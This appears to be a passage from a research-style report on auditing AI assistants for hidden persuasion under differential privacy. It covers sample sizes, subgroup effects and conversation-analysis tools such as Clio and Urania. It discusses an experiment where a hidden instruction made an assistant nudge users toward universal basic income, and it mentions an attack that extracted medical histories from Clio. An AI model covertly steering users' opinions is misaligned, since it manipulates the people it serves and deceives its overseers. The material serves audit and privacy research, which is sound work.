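| ε | A 10 percent suspicion could become | People needed, local | People needed, central or distributed |
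|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 percent | 23.5 million | 22,000 |
| 1 | 23 percent | 275,000 | 6,200 |
| 4 | 86 percent | 56,000 | 5,600 |
| 7 | 99 percent | 37,000 | 5,600 |

An auditor who uses totals has almost no reason to set ε above 1, because a larger ε reduces the required sample by only a few hundred people. With 22,000 participants, the auditor could even use an ε of 0.1. Raising ε is more tempting with local privacy, because going from 1 to 4 cuts the required sample by four-fifths, but it also removes most of the protection.

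### Does a large ε protect anyone?

An ε of 7 can turn a faint suspicion into near certainty, so it seems misleading to call the result private. In *What's up with all these large privacy budgets?*, Ted takes this objection seriously and suggests several responses, using the example of a fictional hospital that can't train a useful model with an ε below 42.

Simply adding budgets together often overstates the risk, so better accounting might show that the true figure is 21. A finer analysis might then show that each hospital visit has an ε of 7 and each diagnosis an ε of 2. The hospital can also hire experts to attack the system, since the formal guarantee assumes an attacker who has unlimited computing power and already knows almost everything. Finally, the hospital should consider what it would do otherwise. Organizations that reject a large ε usually publish anyway with weaker, improvised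 methods, and Ted would rather have a large bound than none.

These are good arguments for a hospital, but most of them fail for a local audit with one question. The accounting for a single randomized answer is already exact. The person gave only one answer, so there is no smaller unit to analyze. An attack also needs no expertise. At an ε of 7 the device reports the true answer 99.9 percent of the time, so anyone who knows which version the person had, as the provider does, can just read the report. The comparison with alternatives also fails, because distributed privacy is available and gives a better guarantee with fewer people.

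A stronger reply is that noise need not be the only protection. Google's Gboard system also relies on aggregation. Each phone adds noise with an ε of 10, which alone would protect very little, but mixing the reports of many phones lowers the ε of the output to 0.32.

Lagzdin and Ramage describe a similar division of labor in Recorder, Google's app for recording and transcribing speech. If users agree to share data, their phones encrypt some of their transcripts. A key service running in a secure enclave releases the decryption keys only to programs that the phones have approved. Inside another enclave, a language model sorts the transcripts into topics, and a program adds noise to the count for each topic. Google's staff see only the noisy counts. They can change the question they ask the model without weakening the privacy guarantee, because the amount of noise depends on how much one user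 can affect the counts, not on the question.

The enclave keeps Google's staff away from the transcripts, and the noise stops readers of the results from working out what one user said. Neither can replace the other. If someone breaks into the enclave, an ε of 1 doesn't protect the transcripts, because the program adds the noise only at the end. Lagzdin and Ramage acknowledge that current enclaves have known weaknesses.

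Distributed noise has a similar limit. In an audit of 6,200 people, each device adds only a tiny share of the total noise, so the two server operators could read individual answers almost exactly if they colluded. To keep some protection even then, an auditor can have each device add more noise than the total requires, as Gboard does, and recruit more people to compensate. With an ε of 4 on each device, the audit would need about 56,000 people, and colluding operators could still misread some people's answers.

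### Reading a null result

Suppose an auditor surveys 10,000 users under local privacy with an ε of 1 and finds no significant effect, and the provider then announces that an independent audit has cleared its assistant. If the assistant had shifted opinion as much as the hidden UBI instruction did, the auditor would have had only about an 8% chance of finding a significant effect, compared with 5% if the assistant had no effect on opinion.

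A null result therefore needs to come with the smallest effect that the audit could reliably have detected. *Privacy-Robust Incrementality Measurement for Advertising Systems under Signal Loss* (2026) derives this for advertising experiments in which noise goes into each group's total. With N people in each group, an outcome variance of σ² and a noise variance of s² on each total, the smallest detectable effect is

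2.8 × √(2σ²/N + 2s²/N²),

for the same 5 percent level and 80 percent power as before. For the one-bit local report, the calculation is just 2.8 standard errors.

With the 10,000 users, the smallest detectable effect under local privacy is 0.18 SD, about five times the UBI effect. Adding noise to the totals instead, and adjusting for users' earlier opinions, lowers it to 0.026 SD. A result of "no significant effect" would therefore be very informative about a hidden instruction only in the second audit.

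Studies can miss small effects even without privacy noise. The seven weekly surveys in the UBI experiment had standard errors of 0.017 to 0.020 SD, so each could reliably detect only effects of about 0.05 SD or more. Their null results are compatible with the 0.034 SD effect that the final survey found. The hypothetical ballot question was even less sensitive. Its standard error was 1.36 percentage points, so the smallest effect it could reliably detect was 3.8 points, which is enough to decide many elections.

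Auditors should calculate this figure before collecting data and change the design if it is too large. Once they have the data, the range of plausible effects is more informative. In the local audit of 10,000 users, an estimate of zero would still leave a plausible range of −0.12 to 0.12 SD, which includes effects several times larger than the UBI instruction's.

The range must account for the privacy noise, which is easier than accounting for most kinds of error because the auditor knows exactly how the noise was generated. *Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) recommends treating it as one more source of uncertainty and carrying it through the analysis, by simulation if no formula exists. The idea goes back to work on clinical trials in 2009. For tests on yes-or-no data, the 2026 paper found that moderate privacy settings barely reduced statistical power, even with samples of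 15 to 500. An auditor can't cite that finding in support of a small local study, because those settings use a different measure of privacy from ε and the noise is added to a published result rather than to each person's answer.

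## Can a private audit show who is influenced?

An average effect of 0.034 SD, the size found in the UBI experiment, could mean that everyone moved by 0.034 SD. It could also mean that one person in ten moved by 0.34 SD, about as much as after an openly persuasive conversation, and the other nine didn't move at all. Those who moved might be people who are lonely, ill or new to politics, and the average wouldn't show it. Opposite shifts can also offset each other in an average, as they would have in a simple average of support for UBI.

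The effect in the UBI experiment can't have been uniform, because four in ten people in the persuasion group never saw the policy mentioned. Velez and colleagues registered 17 subgroups in advance to see who was influenced most, but even without privacy noise their experiment was too small to distinguish the effects in most of them.

### The price of comparing groups

Suppose an auditor splits a sample into two halves, such as men and women, and estimates the effect in each. Each estimate uses half as many people, so its standard error is about 1.4 times that of the average effect in the full sample. Subtracting one estimate from the other multiplies the error by 1.4 again. The difference between the two effects, which statisticians call an interaction, therefore has twice the standard error of the average effect.

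Interactions are also usually smaller than average effects. If an interaction is half the size of the average effect and its standard error is twice as large, the auditor needs a standard error four times smaller to detect it with the same power, which takes 16 times as many people. The statistician Andrew Gelman used this in an exam question in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018), and went through the reasoning again in a 2023 follow-up with the same title. He asked how many of 1,000 studies with 80 percent power to detect an average effect would find a significant difference between men and women if that difference were half as large as the average effect.

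About 108 estimates would be statistically significant, and about four of those would get the direction wrong. The true difference is only 0.7 standard errors, but an estimate has to reach 1.96 standard errors to be significant, so every significant estimate would exaggerate the size of the difference by a factor of at least 2.8.

For the UBI instruction, the rule of 16 raises the required sample from 27,000 people to about 430,000, or from 5,600 to about 90,000 if the auditor uses earlier opinions. But the rule depends on the interaction being half the average effect. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* distinguishes 12 types of interaction, depending partly on whether the effect reverses, disappears or only weakens in one group. In an example from the blog Data Colada, a follow-up study needs at least twice as many people per group as the original if the effect disappears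 in the second group, but four times as many if it only drops by 70 percent. In the latter case, a study of 100 people in two groups becomes one of 800 people in four.

A fairly small sample is therefore enough to detect dramatic differences. If one half of users moved 0.2 SD toward a policy and the other half moved 0.2 SD away, about 800 people would be enough to show the difference, even though the average change would be zero. Moderate differences require far more people. If the gap of 0.04 SD between people who trusted the UBI assistant and people who didn't is real, an experiment with the same design would need about 26,000 respondents to detect it reliably, ten times as many as took part.

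An auditor can't safely infer from laboratory studies which group is vulnerable. The hidden instruction moved opponents of universal basic income (UBI) more than supporters, whereas the openly persuasive conversation moved supporters by 0.42 SD and opponents by 0.22. Velez and colleagues link the hidden instruction's stronger effect on opponents to exposure. Arguments for UBI were easier for the assistant to work into a conversation than arguments against it, so the people it was nudging toward the policy averaged 3.0 conversations that mentioned UBI, compared with 1.8 for the others. The researchers made both comparisons after seeing the data, but the results suggest that the people most easily persuaded in a debate may differ from those most influenced by a hidden instruction.

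### Noise in a small group

Because the noise on a total doesn't shrink with the group, it does the most damage to the averages of small groups. Suppose a subgroup has m people, half with each version of the assistant, and the audit adds Laplace noise to each version's total. On an opinion scale from 0 to 1, the variance of the estimated subgroup effect is

4V/m + 16/(m²ε²),

where V is the variance of opinion. The first term is ordinary sampling error and the second is privacy noise. They are equal when

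m = 4/(Vε²).

With the UBI experiment's V of 0.1156, the noise doubles the variance in a group of about 35 people at an ε of 1, or 3,460 at an ε of 0.1. In a group ten times as large, it adds only 10 percent.

At an ε of 1, noise is rarely the main limit on the audit. A group of 35 people is nearly useless even without noise, because the smallest effect the auditor could reliably detect would be 0.95 SD. Noise raises that to 1.3 SD. At an ε of 0.1, noise also makes results less precise for groups that would otherwise be informative. In a group of 3,460, it raises the smallest detectable effect from 0.095 to 0.135 SD.

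Earlier opinions help less in small groups than in large ones. They reduce sampling error, but reporting changes in opinion doubles the noise. At an ε of 1, an auditor studying a group of fewer than about 130 people would get a more accurate result by ignoring the earlier opinions, unless the device caps the changes.

The privacy budget available to each group also depends on whether the groups overlap. If an auditor divides users into age bands, each person contributes to only one band, so every band can have the full ε of 1. But the same person appears in breakdowns by party, health, loneliness and trust in the assistant, so those breakdowns must share the budget. If ten breakdowns share an ε of 1 equally, each gets 0.1, and the group size at which noise equals sampling error rises from 35 to 3,460.

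A slightly weaker guarantee can help with long lists of overlapping breakdowns. It adds a second number, δ (delta), which is roughly the probability that the ε guarantee fails. Analysts can then use bell-shaped noise that grows with the square root of the number of breakdowns instead of the number itself, which means less noise once there are about a dozen breakdowns. But δ has to be far below 1/n, where n is the number of people. According to course notes from OpenDP, publishing one randomly chosen person's entire record would satisfy the definition with a δ of 1/n.

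### If membership is secret

Local privacy looks better here than it did for the average effect, if the auditor knows which users to study. Suppose the whole effect falls on one known tenth of users, such as people over 65, and age isn't secret. The effect in that group is ten times the average, so measuring it takes a hundredth as many people. At an ε of 1, the one-bit method needs 2,750 members of the group instead of 275,000 users. An auditor who can't invite members directly would need to recruit 27,500 people at random to find that many.

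This advantage mostly disappears if membership is sensitive, as it would be for loneliness or illness. The device then has to disguise the version, the opinion and whether the person belongs to the group. Disguising membership separately works badly. If the device uses an ε of 0.5 for it, it reports membership truthfully 62 percent of the time. Because real members are only a tenth of users, only about 15 percent of reported members really belong, and the rest are people whose devices reported falsely. An effect of 0.34 SD among members would look like 0.05 SD among reported members.

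As with the average effect, combining the facts before adding noise works better. The device could report "not a member," "match" or "no match," where a match again means a yes under the suspect version or a no under the ordinary one. At an ε of 1, it sends the true report 58 percent of the time and each of the other two 21 percent of the time. False reports from nonmembers are equally likely to be "match" or "no match," so they cancel on average when the auditor subtracts one count from the other. They still add random error, and this method needs about 204,000 people.

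Noisy totals work much better. Everyone's device takes part, but nonmembers' devices add zero to the total, and secure aggregation hides which devices those were. If the auditor splits the budget evenly between counting members and measuring their opinions, the audit needs about 370 members.

The table shows how many randomly recruited people an audit needs if a group moves by 0.34 SD and nobody else moves. These are original calculations that assume an ε of 1 and don't use people's earlier opinions.

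| Share of users affected | Average effect (SD) | Noisy totals, membership secret | Local privacy, membership public | Local privacy, membership secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.034 | 3,700 | 27,500 | 204,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.0034 | 37,000 | 275,000 | 19 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.00034 | 370,000 | 2.75 million | 1.9 billion |

If the group is ten times rarer, the first two methods need ten times as many people to find enough members. Local privacy with secret membership needs about a hundred times as many, because the signal shrinks while the noise from nonmembers hardly does. Local privacy with secret membership therefore can't both protect a rare, sensitive group and show what happened to it, so an auditor needs secure aggregation or an enclave.

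### Letting the data find the groups

So far the auditor has chosen the groups. An auditor who doesn't know which people to worry about can instead estimate the conditional average treatment effect (CATE), a function τ(x) that gives the expected effect for a person with any combination of traits x. Few researchers have tried to estimate it privately. Stewardson and colleagues, reviewing private methods in September 2026, cited only two papers on effects that vary between people.

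*Differentially Private Estimation of Heterogeneous Causal Effects* (Niu, Nori and colleagues, 2022) presents a general procedure for estimating how effects vary between people under differential privacy. The main version, a DR-learner, has three stages.

1. A quarter of the people train a model that estimates each person's chance of receiving the treatment.
2. Another quarter train a model that predicts the outcome from a person's traits and treatment.
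3. For each person in the remaining half, the program uses both models to calculate a score. It is the same score that Lebeda and colleagues average to get the overall effect. A third model then learns to predict the score from people's traits.

Each stage adds its own noise. If all three stages used the same people's data, the total ε would be three times as large. Each person's data enters only one stage, so every stage can use the full privacy budget, but each model is trained on fewer people's data. A randomized audit could skip the first stage because the provider already knows each user's chance of getting the suspect version.

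Niu and colleagues tested the procedure on records of 148,160 voters from an experiment with get-out-the-vote phone calls. The calls had almost no effect on turnout, so the researchers added an artificial one to check their estimates against. It lowered turnout by 17 percentage points for a 25-year-old who had voted in 2000 and by 25 points for a 50-year-old who had, and it didn't change turnout among people who hadn't voted that year. They then trained the models on samples of 500 to 32,000 people.

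For comparison, they ran a simpler method that gave everyone the same estimated effect. Its mean squared error was about 0.016 in almost every test. That equals the variance of the planted effects, which is the error from knowing the true average and ignoring all differences between people. With almost no privacy (an ε of 16), the flexible methods had lower error than the simpler one once they had data from about 3,000 people. At an ε of 1, they needed about 20,000. Tightening ε from 16 to 1 multiplied the flexible methods' error by about 1,000 with only 500 people, but by less than ten with 32,000.

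An influence audit would probably need more than 20,000. If a tenth of users move by 0.34 SD and the rest don't move, the effects have a standard deviation of about 0.1 SD of opinion. The planted effects varied by at least 0.25 SD of turnout, so they were much easier to detect.

Most of the lost accuracy came from variance. Across this dataset and five simulated ones, strong privacy often increased the DR-learner's variance about tenfold, while its bias changed by a factor of two at most. Niu and colleagues consider this good news because bias is more serious when a policy decision depends on the estimate. Adding people can also reduce variance but may not reduce bias. But variance is a particular problem for an auditor searching for victims. With 16,000 voters, the estimated effect by age was a smooth curve at an ε of 8 and a jagged one at 4 or below. An auditor who used a jagged curve to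 find the most affected age would often pick a peak caused by noise.

Schröder, Melnychuk and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Differentially Private Learners for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, add noise at a different point. The two models in their first stage are private, but the final model, which estimates the effects, is trained without noise. Their method calculates how much one person's data could change the final estimates and adds noise in proportion. The final model can therefore be a neural network or another common type, whereas Niu and colleagues' experiments use one kind of model, which adds up a separate curve for each trait.

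One version answers a fixed list of questions, such as the size of the effect in each of eight age groups. Another adds a random curve to the whole function relating traits to effects, then releases the result, so anyone can look up any combination of traits as often as they like. The fixed list suits an audit better because the random curve can overstate or understate the effect for a whole range of similar people at once. A public function would also show a would-be manipulator which kinds of people are easiest to influence.

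Schröder and colleagues tested both versions on simulated data with 3,000 people, asking for 300 estimates at a time. They also tested the fixed list on 14,719 intensive-care records, with 1,312 estimates, and on gene data from 9,659 cancer patients, with 2,659 estimates. As ε increased, the estimates approached those of the method without privacy. They call the loss of precision on the cancer data fairly small.

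These tests were easy compared with an influence audit. In the simpler simulation, the effect ranged from 1 to about 5.5, while random variation moved each outcome by at most 1 in either direction. In the cancer data, the researchers assigned everyone the same effect. In the intensive-care data, they altered the outcome so that it responded more strongly to treatment.

The formula for the noise shows how demanding a small effect would be. In the fixed-list version, the standard deviation of the noise is

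γ × 5√(2 ln n × ln(2/δ))/(εn),

where n is the number of people in the second stage and γ is the most that one person can sway the answers, before dividing by n. Take 10,000 people, an ε of 1 and a δ of one in 100,000. For a single average on an opinion scale from 0 to 1, γ is at least about 1, so the noise is at least 0.0075. The UBI effect was 0.0116. Adding Laplace noise to two simple totals for the same 10,000 people would produce noise of only 0.0004. For a subgroup containing a tenth of them, γ is about ten times larger and the noise is at least 0.075, against an effect of 0.116 if that tenth moved by 0.34 SD. The general method pays heavily for its ability to handle almost any model, and an auditor who can name the groups in advance should use totals.

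Schröder and colleagues also acknowledge that no existing method quantifies the uncertainty that privacy adds to such estimates. Without such a method, an auditor could report that an effect seems largest among new users but couldn't say how likely the pattern is to be real. Both methods also assume a trusted data holder, so an audit would have to run them in an enclave.

Some of the difficulty would remain even if nobody cared about privacy. Liu and Neykov (2026), in *Global minimax rates for heterogeneous treatment effect estimation*, worked out how accurate the best possible method can be in the worst case. The answer depends on the number of traits, d, and on how smoothly the effect changes with them, γ (unrelated to the γ above). In the favorable case, which includes randomized experiments, the mean squared error shrinks no faster than in proportion to

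n^(−2/(2 + d/γ)).

If the effect depends on one trait and has a smoothness of 1 (roughly, it can't jump), halving the typical error takes eight times as many people, compared with four times for a simple average. With five traits it takes 128 times as many, and with ten about 4,000. These figures are for accuracy averaged over all kinds of people. Requiring accuracy for every kind at once adds a penalty that grows with the logarithm of n.

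Real effects may be much simpler than the worst case. If only age and loneliness matter, and the auditor knows that, the auditor can ignore the other traits. But an auditor can't assume that feeding 30 traits into a flexible model will reveal a small group of strongly affected people, because the number of possible groups grows much faster than the number of users.

### Blank cells

Statistical offices often withhold any table cell that covers fewer than a set number of people, such as ten. This practice, called small-cell suppression, is simple, but it hides the groups an auditor may be most worried about. If 6,200 people take part in an audit and one in 200 has a particular illness, that group has 31 people. Dividing them by two versions and five possible answers leaves about three people per cell, so the rule would withhold all ten cells.

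The 31 people together could still show a very large effect, so an auditor should calculate the subgroup effect before deciding whether to publish it. With secure aggregation, the auditor has to make this choice before the survey, because the servers can't break the results down further than the boxes the devices fill in. For a rare group, each device could add its answer to one total for its version instead of marking one of five boxes.

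Suppression also provides less privacy than it seems to. If only one group is hidden, anyone can recover its figure by subtracting the others from the overall total. The threshold can also reveal which group a person belongs to. If a group of nine is hidden but appears when one more person joins the study, that person must belong to it. Comparing a noisy count with the threshold solves this second problem but sometimes hides a group that was large enough to report.

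Replacing suppression with noise still treats groups unequally. A presentation of NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* lists noise's greater impact on small groups as a hazard and warns that differential privacy "can create or amplify systemic bias." In an influence audit, this bias would favor the provider. The people most at risk may be a small group, such as those who talk to an assistant for hours a day during a mental health crisis, and readers can easily mistake a blank cell or a very wide range of plausible effects for evidence that the group was unaffected.

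Merging rare groups helps only if they respond alike. If an auditor combines a group that moved by 0.34 SD with an equally large one that didn't move, the combined effect is 0.17 SD. Measuring an effect half as large takes four times as many members, and the combined group is only twice as common, so the auditor must recruit twice as many people as before.

### Choices that can work

The most useful thing an auditor can do is name a few groups before collecting data. If there were no effect in any of 17 subgroups and the tests were independent, testing each one at the usual 5 percent level would still produce at least one false alarm 58 percent of the time. Velez and colleagues adjusted their 17 results for this. The strictest common correction, which divides the 5 percent by the number of tests, would require almost twice as many people to detect the same effect in any one group.

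Data Colada suspects that many published interactions come from researchers who found nothing and kept splitting the data until something was significant, for example by the age of participants' fathers. A private audit makes this harder because every new split uses some of the privacy budget (ε). This protection works only if researchers have to query the data through a program, since anyone with the raw file can try as many splits as they like. Naming the groups in advance also lets the auditor keep them from overlapping, so that each group gets the full ε.

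Oversampling, or recruiting more people from a rare group than its share of the population, solves much of the problem of finding members. The 1-in-100 group in the table needs 37,000 recruits if they are chosen at random, but only about 370 if members are recruited directly. An auditor surveying 6,200 people could reserve 370 places for members and give their answers less weight in the overall average, which would be barely less accurate. But if the invitations go to a clinic's patients, taking part reveals that someone is a patient. Adding noise to the results doesn't hide who was invited, so the clinic should send the invitations itself and never give the auditor a list of names.

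Finally, an auditor can test whether the effect varies between users without naming any group. If everyone moves by the same amount, the average changes but the spread of opinions doesn't. If only a tenth of users move, by 0.34 SD, the variance of opinion under the suspect version rises by about 1 percent. Detecting that from a single survey would take about 580,000 people. Changes in each person's opinion vary much less than the opinions themselves, so the same movement raises the variance of the changes by about 5 percent, and roughly 26,000 people are enough if the changes follow a bell curve.

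The test suits secure aggregation because it needs only the sum of the changes and the sum of their squares for each version. Chen and colleagues' procedure already collects both, but the squares would need a larger share of the privacy budget. If half of an ε of 1 went to the squares, the test would need about 35,000 people.

Measuring the spread of opinion changes can give the wrong answer in both directions. Someone who already strongly agrees with a policy can't move further up the scale, so an equal push on everyone would produce unequal changes. And if the people who moved most would otherwise have moved the other way, the spread might not grow. A positive result also doesn't show who moved. To find out, the auditor could use one set of volunteers to search for likely groups and a fresh set to test them. Because nobody belongs to both sets, each can use the full privacy budget, and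 chance patterns in the first are unlikely to recur in the second.

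## What can private analysis of real conversations reveal about influence?

An auditor who finds that users' opinions changed will want to know what the assistant said to change them. Providers already run tools that summarize huge numbers of conversations without showing the conversations to an analyst. Anthropic and Google have published the designs of theirs, and outside researchers have used Anthropic's. Measuring how often a subject comes up with these tools costs far less than measuring a change of opinion with a survey. But the tools were not built to measure influence, and they leave out most of what an influence audit needs.

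### Sorting conversations with a model

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's tool, formerly called Clio and now Anthropic Insights. A model reads each conversation in a sample and answers set questions about it, such as what task the user wants done. The tool counts the answers to questions with fixed options. For open questions, it turns each answer into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning and groups similar answers into clusters. A model then writes a title and a short description for each cluster. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

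The tool protects privacy in several layers. The model has instructions to leave out personal details when it answers the questions and when it describes the clusters. The tool drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts. Finally, a model checks the descriptions and removes any that still contain private information.

Clio's layered protections don't provide a formal privacy guarantee. Tamkin and colleagues say differential privacy is hard to apply because Clio's output is free text, and nobody can calculate how much one conversation might change what a language model writes. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested a local copy of Clio on synthetic medical chats and found that an attack could extract a target's medical history in up to 65 percent of cases. Anthropic acknowledged the general risk, commented on how feasible such an attack would be,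 and listed fixes it was exploring. Annamalai and colleagues doubt that any fix will be enough without a formal guarantee. Kairouz also worked on Google's competing tool, which has a formal guarantee.

When Anthropic's safety staff use the tool to look for abuse, they turn off two of its layers, the minimum cluster sizes and the final check, and they can trace results to individual accounts. The tool limits what a research analyst sees, but Anthropic still holds the conversations.

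### Summaries from noisy keywords

Google's tool, Urania, gets its privacy guarantee by keeping the conversations away from the model that writes the summaries. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the process in four steps.

1. A program groups similar conversations, adding noise so that no single conversation can move the center of a group very far.
2. It adds noise to the size of each group and skips groups that appear too small.
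3. A model picks up to five keywords for each of a sample of conversations in the group, choosing from a fixed list. The program adds noise to the keyword counts.
4. A model writes a summary from the most common keywords alone.

The total ε is the sum of the budgets for the centers, the sizes and the keyword counts. The fourth step uses no budget because it works only with results that are already noisy. Noise sometimes makes an empty group look large enough to keep. Urania then gives that group random keywords, so its summary may describe conversations that never took place.

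Google tested Urania with an attack designed to detect whether a particular sensitive conversation was in the data. Knop and Liu (2025), in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, report that the attack had an AUC of 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against a version without differential privacy. AUC is the chance that the attack ranks a conversation that was in the data above one that wasn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Google built the version without differential privacy as a simplified imitation of Anthropic's Clio, so the 0.58 doesn't describe Clio itself.

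Both scores are close to what guessing would achieve, but results from one weak attack are poor evidence about stronger ones. The privacy guarantee matters more because it covers every attack. At an ε of 1, no attack on a single conversation could score above about 0.73.

However, Urania's guarantee covers a single conversation, and one person may have many in the data. If each conversation has an ε of 1, simple addition gives someone with 80 conversations an ε of 80, which is too high to be a meaningful limit.

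Despite the noise, language models acting as judges preferred Urania's summaries up to 70 percent of the time in one comparison. Knop and Liu suggest that general, frequent keywords make the summaries more focused. But Urania covered fewer topics as the privacy budget tightened, so it may miss a rare topic that an auditor is looking for. Google has since used Urania on live data. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) applies it to conversations in which people asked Google's Nano Banana to create or edit images.

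Both companies' tools could easily miss hidden persuasion when they sort conversations by topic. The UBI assistant commented on the policy so briefly that five keywords for a chat about a household budget might not include UBI, even if UBI were on Urania's list. Anthropic Insights assigns each conversation to a single cluster, so it would probably file the same chat under budgeting advice.

An auditor would do better to ask about persuasion directly, for example, "On what subject, if any, did the assistant give an opinion that the user hadn't asked for?" At the UBI assistant's rate of 3.4 percent, a sample of 250,000 conversations would contain 8,500 such cases, enough to form a visible cluster even if the auditor had never thought to look for UBI.

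### Reading transcripts in an enclave

The Recorder app uses a stricter design that Google calls provably private insights. An enclave runs the open-source model Gemma 3 4B and releases only noisy topic counts. Lagzdin and Ramage report a privacy guarantee of ε = 1 per user.

*Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) explains what outsiders can check. Before a phone uploads anything, it confirms that the service holding the decryption keys runs published code. The phone also attaches a policy that names the programs allowed to process the upload, the privacy parameter ε they must use and how many results the upload may count toward. A public log records these policies, so Google can't quietly give some phones a weaker one.

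However, Cheu and colleagues note that the system treats every upload as a separate unit, so the ε of 1 covers a whole person only if that person's phone uploads once in the period. Seven daily uploads would give a weekly ε of up to 7. The researchers also say the system doesn't yet prevent leaks through side channels, such as the length of an encrypted file or the time a program takes to run.

Google's newest protocol protects people's data even if an enclave fails. Earlier forms of secure aggregation at Google required phones to stay online through several rounds of messages. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes a system in which each phone sends one encrypted message. The server adds the messages while they are still encrypted, and small committees of phones help decrypt the noisy total. An enclave runs the protocol so that outsiders can verify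 the code, but no individual's data is readable even inside it. Google announced the system for SafetyCore, an Android service that supports on-device safety features, to measure how well its detection tools work.

This protocol can't replace the Recorder system for analyzing conversations, because a model can't process a transcript that stays encrypted. The phone would have to classify the conversation itself and send only the answer. Cheu and colleagues chose enclaves partly because models small enough to run on a phone are worse at this.

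| System | What comes out | Protection for people in the data | Where conversations are readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Insights | Descriptions and counts of clusters | Instructions to the model, minimum sizes and reviews | Anthropic's servers |
| Urania | Summaries written from noisy keywords | A formal ε for each conversation | The provider's servers |
| Provably private insights | Noisy counts by topic | A formal ε for each upload, plus an enclave | The user's phone and the enclave |
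| One-message aggregation | Noisy totals | Noise, encryption and an enclave | Only the user's phone |

The Recorder design would be harder to apply to an assistant like Claude or ChatGPT. A Recorder transcript is created on the phone, so Google never needs a readable copy. A cloud assistant has to read a message to answer it, and analyzing messages in an enclave doesn't protect the copy in the provider's ordinary logs.

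### Three outside studies of Claude

Anthropic's 2026 pilot is the best test so far of what outsiders can learn from such a tool. The partners were Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) explains how the studies worked. Stanford and Oxford each studied about 250,000 conversations from Claude.ai, and METR studied about the same number from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. All the conversations were from April and May 2026 and involved users on consumer plans.

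The partners wrote the questions but saw only the tool's output. Anthropic's staff helped them put the questions into a form the tool could use. Each partner then tried its questions on WildChat, a public collection of AI conversations, and could revise them once more. After a legal and privacy review, Anthropic ran the questions on Claude data.

Anthropic's staff read every cluster description before sharing it with the partners. Depending on the study, they redacted or removed between 1.8 and 3.3 percent of the clusters, covering 3.0 to 4.3 percent of conversations. They shared most descriptions of misuse but withheld those that explained how users had evaded Anthropic's safeguards. The partners had about 60 days to analyze the results, and Anthropic asked them to make some corrections to their descriptions of the method.

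Testing the questions on WildChat first didn't catch every problem. WildChat contains more casual and creative chats than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked on it produced misleading categories on Claude data. Anthropic removed one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that the wording had misled the model. Anthropic says its own researchers rewrite their questions over several weeks, but the partners couldn't do this because every new set of results would have needed another privacy review.

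In an influence audit, a question could do well on WildChat and still miss the persuasion, because WildChat presumably contains no conversations with the hidden instruction under investigation. The auditor could write artificial conversations containing a known amount of persuasion and see how many the tool catches. Tamkin and colleagues did this for topics, using 19,476 synthetic chats. Clio categorized them with 94 percent accuracy, compared with 5 percent for random guessing.

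That figure doesn't apply to persuasion. Anthropic warns that the original tests covered only what conversations were about and should not be cited for judgments about the model's behavior or the user's feelings. It also warns against questions that force an answer, because a tool that has to name a problem in every conversation will find one, however small. An auditor who asked "How did the assistant try to influence the user?" would find influence everywhere, so the question should allow the answer "it didn't."

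Cluster descriptions also tend to exaggerate. Anthropic's instructions favor descriptions that state harms clearly, and a conversation in which the assistant merely agreed with someone may end up in a cluster about "uncritical sycophancy." Cluster sizes are unreliable too, because two runs on the same data produce different clusters. To compare two versions of an assistant, an auditor should therefore count the answers to a fixed multiple-choice question and use the clusters only to help explain the counts.

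### The privacy test

Before publishing the results, Anthropic gave them to a team at Imperial College London and asked it to identify users. The team had two weeks, $1,000 in Claude credits and a document listing the harms Anthropic wanted to rule out. These harms included linking a named person to a conversation and learning something sensitive about a small group.

The team didn't identify anyone, but it linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description had kept some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic didn't count this as a violation, since the project had many unrelated users, but it plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster.

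This is useful evidence about the published clusters, but the test assumes a limited attacker. Anthropic's threat model, which defines the attackers the system must withstand, covers outsiders who work from published results and public information. Anthropic considers interfering with the data beforehand possible but impractical. Annamalai and colleagues object that the test therefore doesn't rule out their attack, and that people learn more from an audit that assumes a stronger attacker than seems likely.

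The threat model also depends on separate samples. Each study in the pilot drew its own random sample from its own time window, so combining studies reveals little about any one person. Anthropic says it would revisit this reasoning if it ran several studies on one sample or supported longitudinal research, which follows the same people over time. An influence audit that compares people's opinions before and after a change to the assistant is longitudinal, so it would not have the separate samples that the threat model depends on.

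### How often politics comes up

The tools are already good at measuring exposure, meaning how often a subject comes up. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. About 5.75 percent of US conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51 percent were specifically about elections or voting. Requests for advice on whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01 percent. According to EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026), the week was September 21 to 27, and 0.01 percent is the top of the plausible range for these requests.

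Users' exposure to AI influence can change quickly. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day, about 10 percent of US conversations touched on politics and more than 5 percent were about elections or voting. The share about elections was roughly ten times what it had been in September. Most people wanted information, but they were much more likely to ask for help deciding in judicial races and on ballot measures. Voters often know little about these contests beforehand, so an assistant's slant might matter more there than the average suggests. An auditor who sampled only an ordinary week would miss most of this.

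The figures also depend heavily on definitions. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* puts politics at about half a percent of US conversations, using data Anthropic published for April and May. Anthropic's September figure for politics is more than ten times higher, mainly because it includes any conversation that touches on policy or social issues, whereas each conversation in the spring data has only one main topic.

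Sampling error is small at this scale, about 0.03 percentage points either way for the 0.51 percent estimate. Classification errors can distort the estimate much more. If the true share were 0.51 percent, a model that correctly flags every conversation about elections but also wrongly flags 1 percent of the others would produce an estimate of 1.5 percent, about three times the true share.

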